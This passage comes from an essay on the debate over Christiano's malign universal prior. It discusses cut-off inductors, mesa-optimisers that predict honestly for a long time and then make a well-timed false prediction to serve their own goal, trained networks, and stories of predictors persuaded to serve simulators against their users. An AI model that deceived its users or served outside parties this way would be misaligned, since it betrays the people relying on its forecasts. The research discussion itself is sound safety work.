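The hypotheses that remain are compact predictors that leave out most of the world's detail. For a camera pointed at a street, a good one might model daylight, traffic and the habits of pedestrians, but not atoms. The critic of cut-off inductors argued that these programs would not be scientific hypotheses in the usual sense. The inductor would work only because it had searched through a vast number of programs to find some that predicted well. The search might find another induction algorithm that is faster and has a more sensible prior.

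The proponent had no objection to that, since the aim was a computable predictor that worked well, and most science outside particle physics also consists of finding good approximations. The critic replied that scientists judge a theory by its own simplicity, not by the complexity of the approximations they use to work out its consequences. The critic added that people want a predictor not only to have a good record but also to generalize to new situations, avoid self-fulfilling predictions, and have no goals of its own. The critic saw no reason to expect any of this from a predictor whose hypotheses aren't meant to describe reality. The proponent relied on the error bound, which still allows a few well-timed false predictions.

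They also disagreed about whether an inductor inside the inductor would win. The proponent thought a general learner that discovers a program P is almost never the shortest way to run P. The critic answered that describing a moderately complex world can easily take more bits than describing many kinds of learner.

Both claims can be true, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a learner is 1,000 bits long and has to learn 50,000 bits of facts about the world from the data. It starts with far more weight than any program that already contains the facts, but it loses about 50,000 bits' worth of weight through errors while learning them, which brings its total to 51,000 bits. A program that contains the same facts, written in the same internal language, plus 600 bits to interpret them, has a total of 50,600. It finishes 400 bits ahead because it needs no code for learning. This supports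 the proponent, but only if the length limit N is at least 50,600. If N is 10,000, only the learner is short enough to be included, so a strict limit favours programs that learn.

A program can learn without having aims. The critic was worried about mesa-optimisers, which are programs produced by a search that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal. A mesa-optimiser could predict honestly for a long time and then make a false prediction to serve its goal, as the manipulators would. But the reason for expecting it to have much weight is different. Steiner stresses that manipulators get their influence from short programs with enough computing power to simulate whole worlds, and the time limit removes this advantage. A mesa-optimiser would need to be a short and fast predictor, presumably because pursuing goals helps it predict. The danger of a badly timed error therefore returns,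 but Christiano's argument about simple worlds gives no estimate of how likely that error is.

One participant noted that on real hardware a program might do more than print predictions, such as try to trick the computer running it. Another accepted that an agent built around a cut-off inductor would have problems, and said they wouldn't want to trust it with humanity's future. But they didn't expect it to fail soon if its designers added a few simple protections.

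The cut-off inductor is also impractical except on a tiny scale. Even with N = 100, it has to consider 2^100 strings, or about 10^30. Trained neural networks are the more realistic test of whether the worry carries over.

### Trained networks

There is a mathematical reason to compare trained networks with Solomonoff induction. If a designer repeatedly draws data sources at random from a prior and trains a network to minimize log loss on their data, the best possible network would make the same predictions as a Bayesian who started with that prior. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, build on a proposal by Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) to train networks on the output of programs with limited lengths and running times. If training worked perfectly, the result would resemble a Solomonoff inductor with the same limits.

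Large language models learn mainly from human text, and researchers disagree about whether they approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) argues that they do. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that they don't, because minimizing log loss doesn't by itself create a mixture over programs. Much of the models' predictive success comes from the choice of network and training data.

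Sterkenburg considers the label "approximation of Solomonoff induction" nearly empty, because for any computable predictor one can choose a universal machine and limits that make the predictor qualify. Calling a network an approximation therefore doesn't establish that it shares the faults or virtues of Solomonoff induction.

None of this recent work discusses manipulators, but Li and Teng's results do affect one of the protections against them. They study a predictor whose expected log loss, averaged over data from the whole prior, is within η bits of the best possible. For a source with prior weight w, its squared prediction error can exceed the ideal predictor's by an amount proportional to

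η / w.

The excess, averaged over all sources according to the prior, is only proportional to η. A network can therefore do very well on average but badly on data from a source with little prior weight.

Their proof considers data that start with a rare sequence of bits. If the prior gives that sequence a probability of 2^(−30), and the predictor is changed to treat the bits after it as coin tosses, each changed prediction adds at most 2^(−30) bits to the average loss. With η equal to 0.001, the predictor can therefore be useless for more than a million predictions in a row. It can also be confidently wrong. Giving the true next bit a probability of 1/1,024 after that sequence adds at most about a hundred-millionth of a bit to the average loss, so training has almost no tendency to correct the error.

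For a camera whose true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits, w is 2^(−1000), and the guarantee is almost useless unless η is about that small too. The limit on total error, which holds for exact Solomonoff induction, therefore gives little assurance about a trained network. The guarantee is stronger if training covers the sources that users care about. Li and Teng show that if no source is more than C times as common in use as in training, the average error is at most proportional to log C + C × η. They see this as a reason to add training data for important but rare tasks.

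*From SLT to AIT* gives a closer counterpart to program length. It considers Bayesian learning with a uniform prior over a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If the parameter settings that closely reproduce a good predictor fill a fraction 2^(−500) of the parameter space, the learner's total loss exceeds that predictor's by at most 500 bits, plus a small allowance for the imperfect match. A malign predictor would then need to fill more of the space than an honest one. *From SLT to AIT* only conjectures that some networks weight programs much as a cut-off inductor does, and says this is probably false for networks in general. Ordinary training also adjusts one setting of the parameters step by step instead of updating over all possible settings.

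An experiment by Mingard and colleagues (2025), which Sterkenburg examines, gives some evidence about what networks favour. They chose a network's parameters at random and recorded which true-or-false function it computed. Simple functions appeared much more often, but they measured simplicity with a standard compression method that looks for repeated patterns. Such a method finds no repetition it can use in the digits of π, even though a very short program can generate them. A message from a simulated civilization would probably look just as complicated, however short the program that produced the civilization, so a preference for repeated patterns would not give manipulators the advantage they have in the universal prior.

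## Is it manipulation or correct belief?

Most critics of Christiano's argument try to show that manipulators would have little weight in the universal prior. A critic can also grant that they have significant weight but deny that the inductor is making a mistake. If simulators create most of the situations in which an inductor receives certain data, then an inductor with those data should expect the simulators to interfere.

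In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth recalls his former intuition that the universal prior is simply the right way to reason. If it gave serious weight to the possibility of meddling simulators, people should too, so there was no real attack. A commenter under Xu's essay thought the argument showed that reality is malign, not the prior, and proposed building agents that can cope with being in a simulation instead of looking for a better prior.

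Suppose a thousand inductors have received exactly the same data. One is on a real planet, and the other 999 are in reconstructions whose makers are about to alter the next reading. An inductor that gives the altered reading a probability of 99.9% is perfectly calibrated, because 999 of the thousand will receive it. The one on the real planet gives its users a terrible forecast, but it could not have told from its data that it was the exception.

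This defence works less well for Christiano's original manipulators, who only write a string into a cell of their own world. No inductor has a camera connected to that cell, so an inductor that expects its next bit to come from there is wrong wherever it exists, unless, as some people in this debate believe, a stream of experience becomes real just by being easy to locate in a simple universe.

Another commenter under Xu's essay distinguished two reasons why manipulators might outweigh the honest program. First, they might value the inductor's world for the life in it, and so simulate it more than other worlds. The commenter thought the inductor would then have a good argument that it lives in a simulation. Second, they might be ahead only because the honest program needs bits to locate the camera. The commenter considered this advantage malign, because it penalizes the truth for how programs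 must produce their output and not for any complexity in the world.

### Matolcsi's argument without program lengths

In Matolcsi's story about the alien war, the predictor that tells humanity to surrender reasons from the number of simulations, without considering program length. A real civilization rarely faces a decision this important, but simulators could run millions of such decisions for each real one, with no people or planets behind the predictor's observations. This follows Nick Bostrom's argument that simulated minds may greatly outnumber real ones. The predictor then reasons that one natural purpose of such simulations is to influence real predictors that think this way, and it estimates the simulators' values from the kinds of civilization it expects to be common. Matolcsi needs the universal prior only because an infinite universe would contain infinitely many real and simulated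 decisions, so counting them wouldn't show which kind is more common. One solution is to weight each universe by the length of its program, and each moment in it by the number of bits needed to locate it. He finds the first weighting intuitive and the second very strange. The second implies, for example, that people's experiences matter more if they happen near a conspicuous event, such as the creation of the hottest object in the known universe.

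With these weights, simulators can run one simulation in a place with a short description instead of running millions. Matolcsi thinks the two arguments are otherwise the same, but they also differ in how much extra copies count. Counting observers gives a million copies a million times the influence of one, whereas extra copies add nothing by themselves in the universal prior. Someone could therefore accept the conclusion under one weighting and reject it under the other.

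Matolcsi's version supports sceptics who say that Solomonoff induction has no special defect, since any predictor that took simulations seriously could reach the same conclusion. But it weakens objections about whether life can arise in tiny Turing machines, whether it can control a simple output channel, and whether anyone can compute the prior. Matolcsi considers these questions basically irrelevant because the simulators could live in a universe much like ours, and the predictor only has to make reasonable guesses about them.

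It also means replacing the prior may not help. A simple speed prior gives less weight to the simulators' slow program, but also to a program that simulates the whole real universe to find one camera. If the simulators' universe has to run a thousand times longer than the real one, their program's extra penalty is only log2(1,000), or about 10 bits. A speed prior favours compact predictors that simulate no universe, but that protects users only where such predictors are accurate enough.

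One commenter agreed that Matolcsi had generalized the argument correctly, but thought both versions too informal to trust. Matolcsi replied that the standard simulation argument is still strong, but he had little confidence in the further claim that most simulations of the predictor exist to influence predictors like it. That claim matters a great deal, because a predictor simulated out of historical curiosity has no reason to change its forecast.

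### Beliefs that depend on who holds them

Vanessa Kosoy, the AI alignment researcher who reviewed Xu's essay, thinks the problem is not unique to Solomonoff induction. She illustrates this with a story about wizards who summon an immensely intelligent being to save their world. The being soon masters the world's laws, but she can't explain why she is the summoned saviour and not a milkmaid or a clump of water in the sea. She then works out that many simple universes contain civilizations that would want to simulate a world like this one from the saviour's point of view. The hypothesis that she is in such a simulation doesn't explain the laws any better, but it explains her place in the world very well, so she accepts it and starts to serve the simulators.

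A commenter asked whether Kosoy would come to believe such a story herself if she studied the question long enough. The commenter argued that if she would, she seemed to be on the simulators' side, and if she wouldn't, an equally capable AI shouldn't believe it either. Kosoy answered that the belief depends on one's point of view. The saviour has reason to think that simulators would target her, while the milkmaid has much less, so both can reason well and still disagree.

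Matolcsi's story contains a similar disagreement. A farmer whose planet has been handed to the aliens asks why anyone interested only in the predictor would simulate a farmer's life in such detail. The predictor agrees that this would be a good argument if the farmer existed. Suppose, for illustration, that there are one real world, nine complete simulations of it, and 9,990 simulations of the predictor alone. The predictor should give the real world a probability of one in 10,000, while the farmer, who knows that he exists, should give it one in ten.

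A forecast can therefore be correct for the predictor and wrong for the people who asked for it. Designers could make the predictor assume that its users exist, which would bring its probability up to the farmer's. Matolcsi doesn't think this would be enough, because simulating everyone on Earth would still take only a small share of the resources of a civilization that could use it to influence the future of an entire universe.

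### An inductor that does not expect to exist

Wyeth partly changed his mind at a conference after talking with several researchers, including Kosoy, Demski and Sam Eisenstat. He was persuaded by the point that Solomonoff induction does not include the assumption that its data will reach a reasoner.

Let E be the fact that the data come from a sensor attached to something that reasons. Learning E multiplies the odds of simulators to the real world by

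P(E | simulators) / P(E | real world).

If simulators only imitate data that reach reasoners, the top probability is close to 1. If one in 2^30 of the places where a program might read data in the real world is such a sensor, the ratio is about 2^30. A simulator hypothesis that started 20 bits behind the honest one is then 10 bits ahead. (The figures are invented.)

The designers of the inductor never doubted E, but telling the inductor E at the start would not help. Conditioning on E before the data arrive gives the same odds as learning it from the data. The designers would have to change the prior so that each universe's weight is spread only over places where something reasons. E would then have probability 1 under both hypotheses, and the simulators would still be 20 bits behind.

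People who regard the simulators' weight as correct could object to this change, because finding oneself to be a reasoner may be evidence for a universe full of reasoners over one with hardly any. The new prior would also need a definition of "something that reasons". And manipulators would keep the part of the anthropic update that comes from choosing important decisions over unimportant ones.

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) formally study an inductor that leaves itself out of the world. This is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which plans its actions using a version of Solomonoff induction. AIXI assumes that it acts on its environment from outside and that nothing there can overwrite how it chooses actions. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to someone playing a video game, who sees the screen and presses buttons but doesn't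 expect to be part of the game.

Wyeth and Hutter show that the obvious repair, having the agent predict its actions and observations together as a single sequence, can fail even in a world that only repeats each action back to the agent. For some uncomputable sequences of actions, the probability the agent gives to the correct next observation does not converge to 1. Rescaling the prior's predictions so that they add up to 1 fixes the problem for deterministic worlds. The failure requires an adversary to choose the actions, so the agent might never encounter it by following its own plans.

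A second reviewer of Xu's essay expected manipulators to stop being a separate problem once researchers had a good theory of reasoners that are part of their world. The guarantees for Solomonoff induction cover computable worlds, and a world that contains an exact inductor or responds to its predictions is not computable. Kosoy made the broader point in the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) that Bayesian reasoners generally have guarantees only in environments that match something in their prior.

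The commenter replied to the second reviewer that manipulators can still wait for an important decision on which the inductor will get no feedback. The commenter also suspected that an inductor with a reflective oracle, which can model worlds that contain it, would have the same problem. Kosoy proposes instead that hypotheses describe the world without having to specify how to read one observer's data out of it. She thinks manipulators would survive this change but lose their astronomical lead. The commenter agreed that they would lose one advantage, but expected them to still benefit from aiming at influential decisions. So the missing self-location may explain part of the manipulators' lead, but nobody has shown it explains all of it.

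### The analogy with God

Wyeth compares Christiano's argument to one that might persuade a Cartesian dualist, someone who believes that the mind is separate from the physical world. The argument goes that it seems very unlikely that one would be a thinking being and not a rock, so perhaps another thinking being made the world and takes a personal interest in creatures like itself. It would then be wise to find out what this being wants, in case it overturns the natural order as a punishment. Wyeth summarizes the argument as "I think, therefore God exists" and notes that Descartes in a sense tried to argue this.

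The analogy holds for the initial surprise. Most people are unmoved by the argument because they don't think they could have been a rock. Anyone who wonders about this must be a thinker, since rocks can't wonder. Solomonoff induction can't dismiss the argument this way, because its prior does include data read from rocks. Wyeth concludes that Solomonoff induction would take the argument more seriously than people do.

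The comparison holds less well for the creator. A God who exists from the beginning has to be part of the hypothesis, whereas manipulators evolve from simple laws and add nothing to the text of the program. So although Wyeth's first reaction was that Occam's razor counts against both, the objection that a designer is too complicated is much weaker against Christiano's argument than against the theological one. Manipulators also need not resemble the inductor or care about it, as long as they want something from its users.

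Wyeth also thinks the inductor's surprise is somewhat reasonable. Exact Solomonoff induction can't run in our universe, so an exact inductor would have good reason to be astonished to find itself in a robot here.

Better evidence for simulators is conceivable. Kosoy imagines someone explaining the exact value of a physical constant by showing that simulators like to simulate worlds with that value. This evidence would concern the laws of physics, not the inductor's position, so the milkmaid would have as much reason as the saviour to accept it.

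### What could make a prior mistaken

Perhaps a prior is mistaken if it disagrees with the true weights of the universes, but it is unclear whether such weights exist. In the comments on his post, Matolcsi said he found it plausible that how real each universe is might be an objective fact. Another participant thought the choice of weights was more like a choice of ethics, though mathematical facts might make some choices more natural. A third doubted that any coherent weighting exists. If the true weights depended on program length, there would also have to be a correct universal machine on which to measure that length.

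Some indirect evidence, raised in a different discussion, suggests that fewer mathematical structures may support life than Christiano's argument assumes. If life were common in the simplest structures, we would expect to find ourselves in a fairly generic one, but our universe seems richer than that, with quantum mechanics and continuous space and time. This is only one observation, and a universe that looks rich to its inhabitants might still have a short program.

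A commenter under Wyeth's post said that if the universal prior is correct, the manipulators' world really does matter more than the inductor's, and the manipulators are offering the inductor's users a fair trade, but if the prior gives too much weight to slightly simpler worlds, they are cheating those users. For example, if the true weight halves with every ten extra bits instead of every bit, a world whose program is 100 bits shorter should have about a thousand times the weight, but the universal prior gives it 2^100 times as much. Wyeth replied that anyone who thinks a prior overrates simulations must already believe that simulations deserve less weight, and so should be able to avoid the mistake.

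One could instead judge the inductor by its own standards. An inductor that follows the manipulators meets them, because it has updated correctly and stayed within its error bounds. But these standards can be very easy to meet, especially for agents that act on their predictions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* shows that an unlucky choice of universal machine can make AIXI misbehave drastically. It also shows that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. An agent therefore passes this test whether it obeys every imagined simulator or ignores them all.

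It seems more reasonable to require that a prior include what its designers already know. They know the inductor will be a physical device in the world it predicts, and Solomonoff induction leaves this out. The omission is a mistake whatever the true weights are, but correcting it might still leave simulators with most of the weight.

Users are likely to care most about what they stand to lose, and by that standard even a perfectly accurate belief can be a bad guide to action. Matolcsi thinks there is a decent chance that, after he finishes writing, he will see a message in the sky from his simulators thanking him. He would still turn down a $100 bet on it, because the money would matter far more in the real world than in a simulation. A commenter under his post judged the predictor in the story by the same standard and called it defective because it works well only in simulated worlds.

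An agent can bet this way only if it knows what it values. In another discussion of Christiano's argument, a commenter considered an AI that has to learn its goals by watching people. Simulators might convince it that the people it sees are imitations who secretly share the simulators' values. The AI could then weigh every outcome by its importance and still serve the simulators, because it would have learned from them what is important.
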